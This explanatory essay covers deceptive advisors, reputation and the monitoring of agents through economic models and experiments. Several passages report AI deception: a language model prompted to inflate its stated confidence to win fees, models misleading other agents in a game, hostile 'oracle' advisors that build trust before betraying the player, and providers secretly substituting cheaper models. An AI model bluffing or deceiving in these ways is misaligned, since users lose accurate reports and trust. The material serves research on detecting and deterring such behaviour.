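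These results fit Sobel's model, but no round in Cooper and colleagues' experiment was worth much more than the others. The restrained advisors might have behaved differently if one round had been worth a hundred times as much as the rest. They may also have held back because they disliked misleading people, regardless of the effect on their credibility.

The investors' willingness to follow advice is hard to interpret too. Investing paid only if others also invested, so a recommendation was useful as a signal of what everyone else would do. When Cooper and colleagues showed the investors the same estimate as the advisor, an average of 4.00 of the five still followed recommendations to invest, almost exactly as many as when they hadn't seen it. A patient alone with a doctor doesn't need to predict what other people will do, and so doesn't have this reason to follow advice.

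### Winning a client from an honest rival

A dishonest advisor must win a client before exploiting them, and may have to compete with honest advisors for that client. *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021) reports seven experiments on this competition, with 802 people.

In each of twenty rounds, a client chooses one of two advisers to place a bet on black or white. Both advisers then see the same evidence about which colour is more likely to win, and each recommends a colour with some degree of confidence. The client sees both recommendations and the result before choosing an adviser for the next round.

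Both advisers were computer programs. One always reported the evidence truthfully. The other did so whenever the client had chosen it, but when the client had chosen its rival and the evidence was weak, it recommended the opposite colour with medium confidence. It never contradicted strong evidence, because doing so would too often have made it obviously wrong.

To see why this might work, suppose the client gives each adviser a weight and chooses the one with the higher weight. Kurvers and colleagues assume that the weights change after each round according to

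new wᵢ = wᵢcᵢ² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

where wᵢ is adviser i's weight and cᵢ is the probability that adviser i gave to the colour that won. Say the chosen adviser has a weight of 0.6, the ignored one has 0.4, and the evidence gives black a 55% chance. If both advisers report 55%, the weights stay the same and so does the client's choice. But if the ignored adviser says that white is 75% likely and white wins, its weight rises to 0.65 and it gets the client. If black wins, its weight drops to 0.12. Contradicting the evidence gives the ignored adviser a 45% chance of winning the client in this round, while honesty gives it none.

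Real clients behaved much as if they were following this rule. In six of the seven experiments, they chose the contrarian increasingly often over the rounds, and the seventh showed a weak trend in the same direction. Groups of five who voted on which adviser to use and pairs who could discuss the choice also came to favour the contrarian. Individual clients were most likely to switch when they had just lost a bet and the other adviser had recommended the opposite colour.

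When the evidence is weak, 20 rounds are too few to show which adviser is better. Suppose the advisers disagree 20 times and the evidence favours the honest adviser's colour by 55% to 45% each time. The honest adviser will typically be right 11 times and the contrarian 9 times. This record favours the honest adviser by only about 1.5 to 1, and a client who remembers the latest loss more vividly than earlier wins will easily miss the difference.

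The clients lost no money by choosing the contrarian, because it became honest as soon as they chose it. The experiments therefore show how an advisor can win trust by lying, but they don't test what happens when the advisor then exploits that trust. They also don't show that human advisors behave this way. Kurvers and colleagues report that in earlier studies, people playing the ignored advisor usually exaggerated their confidence instead of contradicting the evidence, and gave more measured advice once the client chose them.

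### Deceptive advice at the chessboard

Chess is convenient for studying deceptive advice because a computer can check afterwards how good each suggested move was. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed giving a player advice from a much stronger chess program, which they called an oracle. The player would not know whether the oracle was friendly, trained to help them win, or hostile, trained to make them lose. A hostile oracle would be likely enough that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. They wanted to use such games to learn how people might handle advice from future AI systems far more intelligent than humans.

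A hostile oracle has to recommend a bad move at some point, but an obviously bad one would end its influence. If it recommends too many good moves first, the player may get so far ahead that they can win without help. A friendly oracle also has a problem, because a hostile one could send any of the same messages. The best move may look bizarre to a human, so the friendly oracle may need to recommend moves that are strong and also look strong to the player.

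In 2023, members of LessWrong tried a version of this setup with human advisors instead of the oracles, which Miller and colleagues did not build. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which a player called Alex played against a chess program with help from three stronger players. One of them, Zane, was honest, and the other two wanted Alex to lose. Alex knew that some of the advice was deceptive, but not which advisors it came from.

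One deceiver, who used the name aphyer, planned to "be almost entirely honest, build trust, and betray him later". The first half of the plan worked. By the end, Alex thought there was a 70% chance aphyer was the honest advisor, and had once played aphyer's suggestion without discussing it, even though the other two advisors preferred a different move. But the chess program played so badly that Alex won before aphyer could do serious damage.

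One of aphyer's attempts at sabotage helped Alex. All three advisors thought a certain queen move was best, so aphyer argued against it by making up a risk that the queen would get trapped. Alex believed this and played a different move. Computer analysis later showed that the risk was real and that the queen move could have lost the game.

Alex won despite being wrong about whom to trust. In comments in *Deception Chess*, Alex described judging the moves rather than the advisors, taking agreement among all three as a strong sign, and avoiding positions that looked risky. This worked because Alex could often recognise a good move once someone suggested it. But near the end, Alex's caution led to the rejection of a sound sacrifice, suggested by Zane, that would have led to a simple win.

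In the second game, Max, who was new to chess, lost by checkmate. Max also had one honest advisor and two deceivers, all much stronger players. The decisive mistake was a capture that one deceiver recommended and the honest advisor called a horrible blunder. Max was running out of time and made the capture at once. By the end, Max was sure that this deceiver was lying, but had not realised that there were two deceivers.

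The wider gap in skill may explain the different result. The advisors could not discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they had to rely on general principles. This made it harder for the honest advisor to show why a suggestion was right. But Max was also short of time and confused about how to write down moves. We cannot separate these causes using two games that differed in so many ways, and Zane never organised a third. Both players also knew from the start that someone was trying to deceive them, unlike a manager who has trusted the same engineer for years.

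### When the fee depends on sounding confident

An advisor may also exploit trust by overstating their competence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studied an AI agent that reports how confident it is about a task before the user decides whether to delegate it. The agent collects a fee for every task it is given, even those it fails.

In the main example, a completed task is worth 1 to the user. A user who does the task always succeeds but spends effort worth 0.5. Delegating it carries a fee of 0.1, and the agent has an 85% chance of success on easy tasks and 15% on hard ones. Only the agent knows whether a task is easy or hard. Delegating is worth 0.75 on average for an easy task and 0.05 for a hard one, compared with 0.5 for doing the task oneself. The user should therefore delegate only if the agent's chance of success is above 60%.

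Some agents always report their true chance of success. Others are strategic and report whatever will earn them the most in fees over two rounds. The user doesn't know which kind of agent they are dealing with, or how often its tasks are easy. If the user delegates the first task, the result may change their opinion of the agent before the second task.

Honest reporting by strategic agents cannot be an equilibrium. If the user believed that every agent reported honestly, they would take a claim of high confidence to mean that the task was easy. If the agent then failed, the user would blame bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail. An agent with a hard task could therefore claim high confidence, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Strategic agents would all do this, so the user's belief would be false.

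How often a strategic agent bluffs depends on how much a failure would hurt it. It bluffs on every hard task if the user trusts it enough to delegate again after a failure. If one failure could lose the agent its next fee, a patient agent bluffs only some of the time, and more often the more the user trusts it. In Sobel's model, an enemy lies less often the more the user trusts it, because it cannot pass off a lie as bad luck.

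Arghal and colleagues then had OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-120b play the strategic agent. They told it the true chance of success on each task, so it could not overstate its confidence by mistake. They varied how much the user trusted the agent and how much the first fee mattered, creating 100 situations. On hard tasks, where the chance of success was 15%, the model reported 85% in 56% of trials. On easy tasks, it reported the true figure 98% of the time.

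In situations where a strategic agent should in theory always bluff, the model bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how often the user would accept a claim of high confidence. The payoffs it wrote down implied a rate of 68%, when the true rate was 100%.

The same thing happened when the model had to judge its own ability. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, it was right about 73% of the time but reported an average confidence of 82% when simply asked. In the game, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with the average difference in confidence between right and wrong answers falling from 28.5 percentage points to 13.9.

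### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues calculated that if an agent bluffed at the measured rates, a user who took every report at face value would lose 68% of the gains from delegation across all the situations. These gains are how much more the user would get with a perfectly honest agent than by doing every task themselves.

Suppose a strategic agent faces 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, with the same payoffs as before. If the agent reported honestly, the user would delegate only the easy tasks and gain 0.25 on each, or 12.5 in total. At the measured rates, the agent claims high confidence on 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. A user who believes it gains 12.25 on the easy tasks but loses 0.45 on each of the 28 hard ones, or 12.6 in total. The net loss is 0.35, so the user would be slightly better off without the agent.

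Knowing about the bluffing doesn't help this user much, because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones well enough to be useful. Only about 59.5% of the tasks that the agent claims high confidence in will succeed, just below the 60% needed to make delegation worthwhile. A user who knows this will do all the work themselves, which avoids the small loss but also gives up the gain of 12.5 that an honest agent would have provided.

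The full calculation, which includes honest agents, gives a less extreme result. Arghal and colleagues found that 71% of the loss came from information missing from the reports, which users could not recover however well they understood the agent. Users could avoid the other 29% if they knew how often the agent bluffed.

The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that its report did not have to be true and that it should maximise its payoff, so the experiment does not measure how often the model would bluff without such instructions. Other wordings of the prompt raised the estimated loss to as much as 85%. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule perfectly, so the results do not show how often real people would believe the claims. With only two rounds, the agent could not build trust over a long period.

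Other models might behave very differently. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested a range of models in another game, where one AI agent knew that one room was deadly and could warn or mislead the others. The informed agent behaved deceptively in 6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra, and in every run with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. A model's maker was a poor guide to its honesty, since rates of deception ranged from 6% to 90% among GPT models and from 59% to 100% among Claude models.

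## Can concern for reputation spoil honest advice?

Clients who know how advisors exploit trust will scrutinise any recommendation that a dishonest advisor would want to make. Honest advisors know this and may change their advice to avoid looking dishonest. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a foreign policy analyst during the Cold War who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. By staying quiet, the analyst would keep officials' trust but deprive them of sound advice.

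In Morris's model, an advisor helps with two decisions. Suppose an engineer advises a manager this year and again next year on whether to replace a machine. Replacing it and keeping it are equally likely to be right, and the engineer's judgement is correct with probability γ. With probability λ, the engineer is honest and wants what the manager wants. Otherwise the engineer is biased and always wants a replacement, perhaps because a cousin sells machines. As with the two suppliers, the manager does best to spend a share of the replacement budget equal to the probability that replacement is right. After each decision, the manager learns which choice was right.

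By the second decision, nobody has a reputation left to protect. An honest engineer says what they think, and a biased one says "replace". When replacement is right, the manager hears "replace" from all biased engineers and a fraction γ of honest ones, which gives a probability of 1 − λ + λγ. When it is wrong, the probability is 1 − λ + λ(1 − γ). The two add up to 2 − λ, so after hearing "replace", the manager thinks replacement is right with probability

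(1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

If γ is 0.9, this is about 0.83 when the manager thinks the engineer is 90% likely to be honest, and 0.52 when the manager thinks the engineer is 10% likely to be honest. In the second case, the engineer hardly moves the manager from 50%, even if the engineer is honest and 90% sure. So an engineer who cares only about the manager making good decisions still has a reason to want a good reputation.

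### Losing trust by being right

Suppose the manager is 80% sure before the first decision that the engineer is honest, that honest engineers tell the truth, and that biased ones always say "replace". If the engineer says "keep", the manager becomes certain the engineer is honest, even if keeping the machine turns out to be a mistake. If the engineer says "replace" and is wrong, the manager's confidence falls to 29%. If the engineer says "replace" and is right, it still falls slightly, to 78%, because an honest engineer would have said "replace" only 90% of the time in that case, while a biased one always would.

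Morris proved that this happens in every equilibrium where the manager learns anything from the advice. Biased engineers may sometimes say "keep" to build up trust, as Sobel's enemies do, but they always say "replace" more often than honest ones. Saying "replace" therefore lowers an engineer's reputation whatever happens afterwards.

An honest engineer who thinks the machine should be replaced must weigh a better decision now against less influence over the next one. The table applies Morris's formulas to engineers who are right 90% of the time. It assumes that biased engineers care equally about both decisions, and so always say "replace".

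| Manager's initial probability that the engineer is honest | How many times as important the second decision must be before an honest engineer has reason to lie |
|---|---|
| 80% | 42 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 20% | 8 |

A well-trusted engineer will hide the truth only when far more is at stake later than now. An engineer under suspicion is tempted to lie even when the later stakes are much smaller, because saying "keep" would gain more trust and the manager would partly ignore a recommendation to replace anyway.

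### How advice becomes worthless

Morris proved that if the second decision is important enough, the first recommendation contains no information. Once honest engineers start saying "keep" against their own judgement, "replace" becomes a stronger sign of bias, which gives the honest engineers who still say it more reason to stop. Saying "keep" also does less harm, because the manager knows that engineers often say it insincerely and gives it less weight. Biased engineers then gain little by saying "replace" and lose a lot of trust, so they stop saying it too. Both kinds of engineer end up giving the same advice, and the manager learns nothing about the machine or the engineer.

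Morris distinguishes three effects of letting the manager judge the engineer by the first recommendation. Two help the manager. Biased engineers may give less biased advice (the discipline effect), and the manager learns which kind of engineer they have (the sorting effect). The third harms the manager, because honest engineers may lie (the political correctness effect). When advice becomes worthless, only the harm remains. Suppose the stake is 100, with losses calculated as in the two-supplier example. A manager who is 80% sure the engineer is honest then loses 25 on average on the first decision, the same as with no engineer. If a different manager made the second decision and knew nothing about the first, the engineer would have no reputation to protect, and the first manager would lose only about 14.

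But advice becomes completely worthless only when the current decision matters little compared with the next one, so a principal may lose good advice on many small decisions but is less likely to lose it on a vital one. If the first decision is more important, there is an equilibrium in which honest advisors tell the truth, and judging them by their advice can only help. Longer relationships are harder to analyse. Morris found an example with no informative equilibrium, even when the honest advisor is extremely patient and the biased one extremely impatient.

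The result also requires the manager to know which way a biased engineer would lean. In Sobel's model, an enemy wants whatever is wrong for the principal, so no particular recommendation looks suspicious, and a friend loses nothing by telling the truth. Engineers can also remain honest if they can prove afterwards what they saw, for instance by keeping the cracked shaft. Morris's argument applies to expert judgement that nobody can document.

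### The mechanic nobody visits

Unlike Morris's manager, who has to do something about the machine, a car owner can stay away from the garage. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) shows that an honest mechanic's concern for reputation can then destroy the business.

In their model, each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants what the customer wants, while a dishonest one replaces every engine. Later customers see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which ones the cars needed. Suppose the right repair is worth £100 to a customer, the wrong one costs them £200, and customers start out 99% sure that the mechanic is honest.

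If an honest mechanic replaces half the engines he sees and a dishonest one replaces all of them, each replacement halves the odds that the mechanic is honest. A visit is worthwhile only while those odds are better than 1 to 2. If they start at 99 to 1, eight replacements in a row bring them below that level, and customers stop coming.

Suppose an honest mechanic, who shares the customers' interests, has replaced seven worn-out engines in a row, and the next car needs a new engine too. Replacing it is worth 100 to the mechanic, but no customers will come after that. A useless tune-up is worth −200, but it proves the mechanic is honest, because a dishonest mechanic never does one. It therefore brings in every future customer, each worth another 100. A mechanic with a discount factor above 0.75 will do the tune-up.

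Customers can foresee this. After seven new engines in a row, they expect a tune-up from an honest mechanic and a new engine from a dishonest one, whatever is wrong with the car. Either repair will be wrong half the time, at an average loss of £50, so they stay away. A seventh new engine would therefore end the business, so after six in a row an honest mechanic is also tempted to do a tune-up whatever the car needs. The same reasoning applies to every earlier customer, including the first, who stays away even though the mechanic is 99% likely to be honest. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 10* that this version of the argument assumes customers always return to a mechanic they know to be honest. Without that assumption, some customers may come, but the honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

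Real garages stay in business, so the model must differ from ordinary life in some way. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) examines which assumptions matter. One is that customers can stay away, which also stops later customers from learning anything. Another is that anything the mechanic does to deserve their business might look like a sign of dishonesty. Only perfectly accurate information about how the repairs turned out can save the garage.

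The market can survive if enough mechanics would do the right repair regardless of the effect on their reputation. With the payoffs above, customers will come if they think there is at least a one in three chance that their mechanic is one of these. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can also be avoided when both the customer and the mechanic have long-term interests. A haulage firm with fifty lorries might accept some doubtful repairs to find out whether a mechanic is honest, because it will benefit from knowing. A driver passing through town would be paying for information that only later customers could use.

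### Experts who want to look able

Advisors whose honesty nobody doubts may still shade their advice to look competent. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) studied experts who care only about how well informed they seem once the truth comes out. Such experts may not report exactly what they know, even though they want to be known for accuracy.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%, but an analyst's research points to 6%. If the two figures deserve equal weight, the analyst's best estimate is 4%. Clients have asked for the research figure and plan to do the averaging themselves. If the analyst reports 6% and growth comes in near 4%, the research will look poor, so the analyst is better off claiming that it pointed to 4%. Clients who believe this will average 4% with 2% and expect 3% growth, instead of the 4% they would have expected had the analyst reported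 the true figure.

Clients who realize this will stop taking the figure literally. In the equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe for this kind of case, the analyst can credibly say only whether the research pointed above or below 2%. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) found that in a related model experts can never credibly send more than two messages, so they can tell you the direction of what they know but not its strength.

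On a yes-or-no question, an expert may be unable to convey even which answer their information favours. Suppose everybody thinks a company's profits have an 80% chance of rising, and an analyst has private information that is right 70% of the time. If that information points to a fall, a rise is still about 63% likely. An analyst who wants to be right will therefore predict a rise whatever their information, and clients learn nothing from the prediction. Honest reporting is an equilibrium here only if the shared estimate is between 30% and 70%, so clients with strong expectations are the least likely to hear that they are wrong.

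### Consistent advice and revised advice

Advice that develops over time can raise both kinds of doubt. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026), in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, tested this in an experiment with 262 people. A computer chooses a blue pot, in which three of the five balls are blue, or a red pot, in which three of the five are red. Each round, the advisor draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and tells a guesser "blue" or "red". The guesser guesses the colour of the pot, which stays the same for ten or twenty rounds. Some advisors earn money when the guess is correct, while others earn it whenever the guesser picks one particular colour.

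Guessers with no other information should always follow the hint, because it is slightly more likely to be right than wrong even if the advisor is probably biased. But when the advisor might be biased, guessers followed only about 75% of hints. They were less likely to follow a hint that differed from the previous one, and less likely to follow a hint the more often the advisor had repeated it.

Kamijo and colleagues think that guessers took repeated advice as a sign of bias and revised advice as a sign of ignorance. Two results support this explanation. When guessers knew that the advisor was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less willing to follow the advice, but revision still did. Guessers whose advisors had changed their minds more often also later rated those advisors more likely to be unbiased. So guessers seem to have taken revisions as a sign of honesty while being less willing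 to follow them.

A revised hint suggests that the evidence is nearly even. If the advisor has seen one more blue ball than red, the odds that the pot is blue are only 1.5 to 1, so a guesser who has drawn two red balls should still say "red". In some sessions, guessers drew one ball each round, which helped them reject wrong hints. For guessers who drew no balls, rejecting a revised hint could only make a correct guess less likely.

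Guessers were somewhat more willing to follow a computer that chose its hints by a rule they knew than to follow a person. Kamijo and colleagues suggest that automated advice could ease the problem, but their results only weakly support this. The difference was largest when the computer was biased, which is when guessers had the least reason to follow it. They also penalised revisions by a possibly biased computer almost as much as revisions by a person. Each version of the experiment had only about twenty guessers, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

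### Advice that nobody tests

A roofer says that a patch won't hold, so the homeowner pays for a new roof, and it doesn't leak. Nobody will ever know whether the patch would have held. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, modelled an advisor in this position, who warns that a project may be too difficult for the standard method. If a worker uses the standard method despite the warning, the result shows whether the advisor was right, but a worker who trusts the warning uses an intensive method that succeeds either way. People therefore learn less about whether the advisor deserves their trust as they come to trust the advisor more.

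Concern for reputation can give an advisor a reason to hold back good projects. In one example, a good advisor's warnings are right 75% of the time and a poor one's 60%, and nobody, including the advisor, knows which kind the advisor is. The first worker uses the standard method and the project fails, as the advisor warned, which raises the probability that the advisor is good from 31% to 36%. The next worker has learned the method by watching and would use it too. The advisor withholds the next project, although it is worth doing, so that nobody uses the method and the worker after that never learns it.

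That worker could work out the method again at an extra cost of 1% of the project's value. This extra cost is just enough to make the intensive method the better choice. From then on, only an outside review, about once in 100 projects, tests the advisor's warnings. A poor advisor can expect this to continue for 500 projects. Lashkery and Lukyanov chose the numbers to show that this can happen, so the 500 is not an estimate for any real firm. The advisor avoids the test because, in the model, losing reputation is assumed to hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help.

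### Punishing every surprise

If many homeowners drop any roofer who recommends a new roof, honest roofers may start recommending one only in the worst cases, say 1% of houses instead of the 5% in the earlier example. If exploiters carry on as before, the odds that a roofer who recommends a new roof is honest fall to about 0.4 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 in that example. Homeowners will conclude that they were right to be suspicious, although their own rule made honest recommendations rarer. Four in every hundred houses with an honest roofer will also get a patch when they need a new roof.

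Such a rule can still do more good than harm. *Good Lies* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2017) describes a patient who follows a doctor's advice today but will change doctors if the doctor recommends a treatment that a biased doctor would profit from. Unbiased doctors then never recommend the treatment, even to patients who need it, while biased ones sometimes do. The patient may miss a useful treatment now but learns something about which doctors are biased, and so whom to consult later. The patient would learn nothing about this if all the doctors told the truth. The rule can therefore suit a patient with a minor complaint who expects serious illness later, but it is dangerous for someone who is seriously ill now.

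A manager who punishes engineers for every surprising recommendation will soon hear only what they already expected, and will gain nothing by paying for advice. Honest engineers will also start avoiding proposals that look suspicious, which makes it harder to distinguish them from a patient exploiter who avoids such proposals until the large contract comes up.

Promising not to punish anyone may not be enough, since Morris's honest engineer fears only that the manager will stop listening. But that engineer loses nothing by wrongly saying "keep", because the manager doubts only their honesty. Pavesi and Scotti found that when the principal is also unsure of the advisor's ability, advisors who care enough about their reputation may tell the truth, because they want to be right. A manager can strengthen this motive by treating a breakdown in a machine the engineer said to keep as seriously as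 an unnecessary replacement.

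## How well do monitoring and dismissal keep an advisor honest?

A manager who wants the engineer to care about breakdowns as well as unnecessary replacements can use pay or the threat of dismissal. Economists study both with the principal-agent model. The principal, here the manager, can see results but not the actions of the agent, here the engineer, and looks for terms that will make the agent prefer the action the principal wants. Stephen Ross set out the model in 1973, Michael Jensen and William Meckling applied it to company owners and managers in 1976, and Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 how pay should depend on imperfect evidence about what the agent did.

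The obvious contract pays a bonus for good results. Suppose that checking a proposal properly takes effort the engineer values at £3,000 and raises its chance of success from 60% to 90%. The bonus must be at least £10,000 to make checking worthwhile, because a 30-point increase in the chance of winning it is then worth £3,000. If luck matters more, and checking raises the chance only from 50% to 60%, the bonus must be at least £30,000, and an engineer who checks properly will still miss it four times in ten. Most people dislike that much risk and want higher pay for bearing it.

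Bonuses also can't make an engineer bear the full cost of a disaster. If bad advice about a new plant loses the firm £5 million, the engineer can't pay it back, and the worst the firm can do without going to court is dismiss the engineer.

### What the threat of dismissal can deter

Suppose an advisor earns 1 per period while employed and nothing after dismissal. One recommendation offers a chance to cheat, which would bring in B this period instead of the usual 1. The principal catches and dismisses a cheat with probability d. If the advisor's discount factor is δ, keeping the job from next period onwards is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating gains B − 1 and loses that future with probability d, so honesty pays if

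B − 1 ≤ dδ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, the future is worth nine periods' pay. Certain detection then deters any B up to 10, but a 10% chance of detection deters B only up to 1.9. For an engineer paid £60,000 a year, these limits are bribes of £540,000 and £54,000 on top of salary.

The condition depends on the advisor's gain, not the principal's loss, and the two can be very different. If a supplier offers the engineer £20,000 to recommend pumps that will cost the firm £1 million, a 10% chance of detection is enough to make the engineer refuse. The threat of dismissal works worst when the advisor can keep most of what the principal loses, as Rita Crundwell did in Dixon.

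The threat of dismissal also works badly against rare, large opportunities. Suppose the builder of a new plant offers the engineer £1.8 million. Even certain dismissal won't deter an engineer who earns £60,000 a year. The firm would have to pay £200,000 a year instead, and if such a contract comes up once in twenty years, it would spend £2.8 million in extra salary to deter one bribe. If the chance of detection were 10%, the salary would have to be £2 million. Dismissal mostly removes small temptations, which a patient exploiter would have passed up anyway.

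The threat also weakens as the job nears its end. The table assumes that δ is 0.9 and that the principal always catches a cheat eventually.

| Advisor's situation | Largest B that dismissal deters |
|---|---|
| The job can go on indefinitely | 10 |
| Bad advice leads to dismissal only ten years later | 4.5 |
| The advisor has a 20% chance of leaving each year anyway | 3.6 |
| The job will last five more years after this one | 4.7 |
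| The job will last one more year after this one | 1.9 |
| This is the last year | 1 |

In the last year, the advisor has nothing to lose and will take anything above the normal salary. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) shows how this can ruin the whole relationship if every advisor would cheat when it was safe. The principal knows that the advice in the last period will be worthless, so the principal dismisses the advisor before it. The period before that then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning repeats back to the first period, so the principal never asks for advice.

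Real principals do consult advisors who are about to retire. One reason is that some advisors may be honest whatever their incentives, which gives the others a reason to imitate them, as the radical did by following the board's policy for three of the five periods. Another reason is that many jobs have no fixed end.

### Making the job worth keeping

So far, we have assumed that a dismissed advisor earns nothing afterwards. If the next job pays 0.8 instead, the advisor loses only 0.2 per period. Even if detection is certain, the threat of dismissal then deters dishonesty only when the extra gain from it is at most 1.8, compared with 9 before.

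Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, start from a worker who can immediately find another job just as good. Dismissal costs this worker nothing, so the worker will shirk. A firm can respond by paying more than the going wage, which gives its workers something to lose. But if every firm does this, no firm's wage is above the others', and the incentive seems to disappear. It returns because firms hire fewer people at the higher wage, and a dismissed worker then faces a spell of unemployment. In equilibrium, workers don't shirk if

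w ≥ z + e + (e/q)(b/u + r)

where w is the wage, z is unemployment benefit, e is the cost of effort to the worker and q is the rate at which firms catch shirkers. The rate at which people leave jobs for other reasons is b, the unemployment rate is u, and r is the interest rate at which workers discount the future.

Suppose effort costs a worker the equivalent of £10,000 a year, 10% of workers leave their jobs each year, unemployment is 5% and the interest rate is 5%. If firms take six months on average to catch a shirker, the last term, which is what they must pay on top of the benefit and the cost of effort, is about £10,000. If they take two years, it is £41,000. If they take six months but unemployment is 10%, it is about £5,000, because a dismissed worker then needs about 13 months to find a job instead of six.

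An engineer with rare skills may find a new job within weeks, so a high salary at this firm may be the only thing dismissal takes away. However, Shapiro and Stiglitz's model assumes that being fired carries no stigma. They accept that fear for their reputation may also discipline workers, and suggest that their mechanism matters most in lower-quality jobs, where employers look less closely at job histories. A financial adviser whom a rival firm hires the next month loses far less than a surgeon who loses a licence and can no longer work as a surgeon anywhere.

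Gary Becker and George Stigler had applied similar reasoning to police and inspectors who might take bribes. Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, sets out their model. An honest inspector earns w. One who takes a bribe and gets caught falls back on an outside wage of v, while one who gets away with it keeps the bribe and the job. If p is the chance of being caught, honesty pays when

p(w − v) ≥ (1 − p) × bribe

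To deter inspectors from taking a £10,000 bribe, their wage must be £10,000 above what they could earn elsewhere if the chance of being caught is 50%, and £90,000 above it if the chance is 10%. According to a short wiki summary of *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974), the government can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. Inspectors then gain nothing extra over their careers, but they still lose the high wage they paid for if they are caught.

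The fee works like a bond, a sum that the agent deposits and forfeits for cheating. Shapiro and Stiglitz raise two problems with bonds. Many workers can't afford one large enough to deter cheating, especially if detection is unlikely. More fundamentally, the employer can claim that an honest worker cheated and keep the money. Outsiders usually know even less than the employer about what the worker did, so a court can't easily settle the dispute.

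Deferred pay has the same weakness. An engineer who accepts a low salary now for a high one later is in effect posting a bond with the firm, and the firm can save money by dismissing the engineer just before the high salary begins. The firm may hold back to protect its reputation, but job applicants often can't tell whether past dismissals were fair. New employees also have little deferred pay to lose. Akerlof and Katz studied employment contracts without explicit bonds and found that, in a variety of simplified cases, paying a wage premium costs the firm less than accepting shirking early in the contract.

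Still, deferred pay is one of the few incentives that work even in the last year of a job. If detection is certain, an engineer who would forfeit a £500,000 retirement payment won't take a £400,000 bribe in the final year, but a 10% chance of detection would deter only bribes of up to £50,000. The firm can also hold back the payment until the new plant has run for five years, when a bad recommendation is more likely to have come to light. To prevent the firm from cheating, a third party could hold the money, but it would have to be able to tell a bad recommendation from bad luck.

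### Random audits

Instead of paying more, the principal can try to catch more cheats. Suppose a manager can afford to have an outside engineer check 10 of the 100 proposals that the firm's engineer submits each year. If the firm's engineer knows which ten will be checked, he can safely cheat on the other 90. If the manager picks them at random, he faces a 10% chance of detection on every proposal, which deters cheating when B is at most 1.9. Deterring it when B is 5.5 requires checking half the proposals. If dismissal is the only penalty, no amount of checking deters cheating when B is above 10. A proposal that large needs checking before the manager signs it, while the check can still prevent the loss.

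An audit doesn't always require expertise. A manager who can't judge a pump can still find out who owns the company that makes it and whether the engineer asked other suppliers for prices. In Dixon, the clerk who filled in for Crundwell carried out such an audit by accident. An employer can arrange the same kind of check deliberately by requiring people who handle money to take long holidays while someone else does their work.

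In theory, if the penalty for cheating is terrible enough, the principal hardly ever needs to check. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* cites a result by the economist James Mirrlees that this "burn them in oil" solution arises naturally in some principal-agent models. An employer whose worst penalty is dismissal can't use it. Criminal punishment is harsher, but the employer has to prove the cheating in court.

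The threat of audits also has to be credible. If audits made every engineer honest, they would never find any cheating, and the manager would be tempted to stop paying for them. An engineer who expected the audits to stop would start cheating again. The manager therefore has to commit to them in advance, for example by signing a yearly contract with the outside engineer.

### What checking costs

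*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) examines the cost of checking in the market for AI services. A company pays a provider to answer questions or write code with a good AI model. The provider can save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and the company can't easily tell from the output which one it used.

In their simplest example, the cheap model costs the provider nothing and its work is worth nothing to the customer. The good model costs 1 and its work is worth 2, so using it creates a gain of 1. The customer can find out which model the provider used only by paying 1 for an inspection. To get good work, the customer must therefore pay 1 to the provider and 1 for the inspection, which uses up the work's value of 2. A customer who doesn't inspect gets worthless work and pays nothing. Either way, the customer gains nothing from a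 service that would be worthwhile if the provider could be trusted.

Random inspection seems to solve this. The customer could inspect one job in ten and pay 10 whenever the inspection shows that the provider used the good model, but nothing for the other jobs. The provider's average pay is still 1, while inspections cost only 0.1 per job, so the customer gains 0.9. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 would be even better. Saig and colleagues proved that in general a customer can keep cutting the cost of inspection in this way, so there is no best contract. Such contracts are the "burn them in oil" solution with rewards in place of punishments, and Saig and colleagues regard them as impractical because the payments become enormous and very rare.

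Saig and colleagues therefore also study contracts in which an inspection can only reduce the provider's pay. In the example, random inspection then saves nothing. If the customer inspects half the jobs and withholds the fee when the provider has used the cheap model, the fee must be 2, because a cheating provider still collects it half the time. Inspections add an average of 0.5 per job, bringing the total to 2.5 for work worth 2. They show that random inspection can still help in other cases under this restriction. A customer who plans to use the provider for years can also threaten to leave, which increases the penalty without raising the fee.

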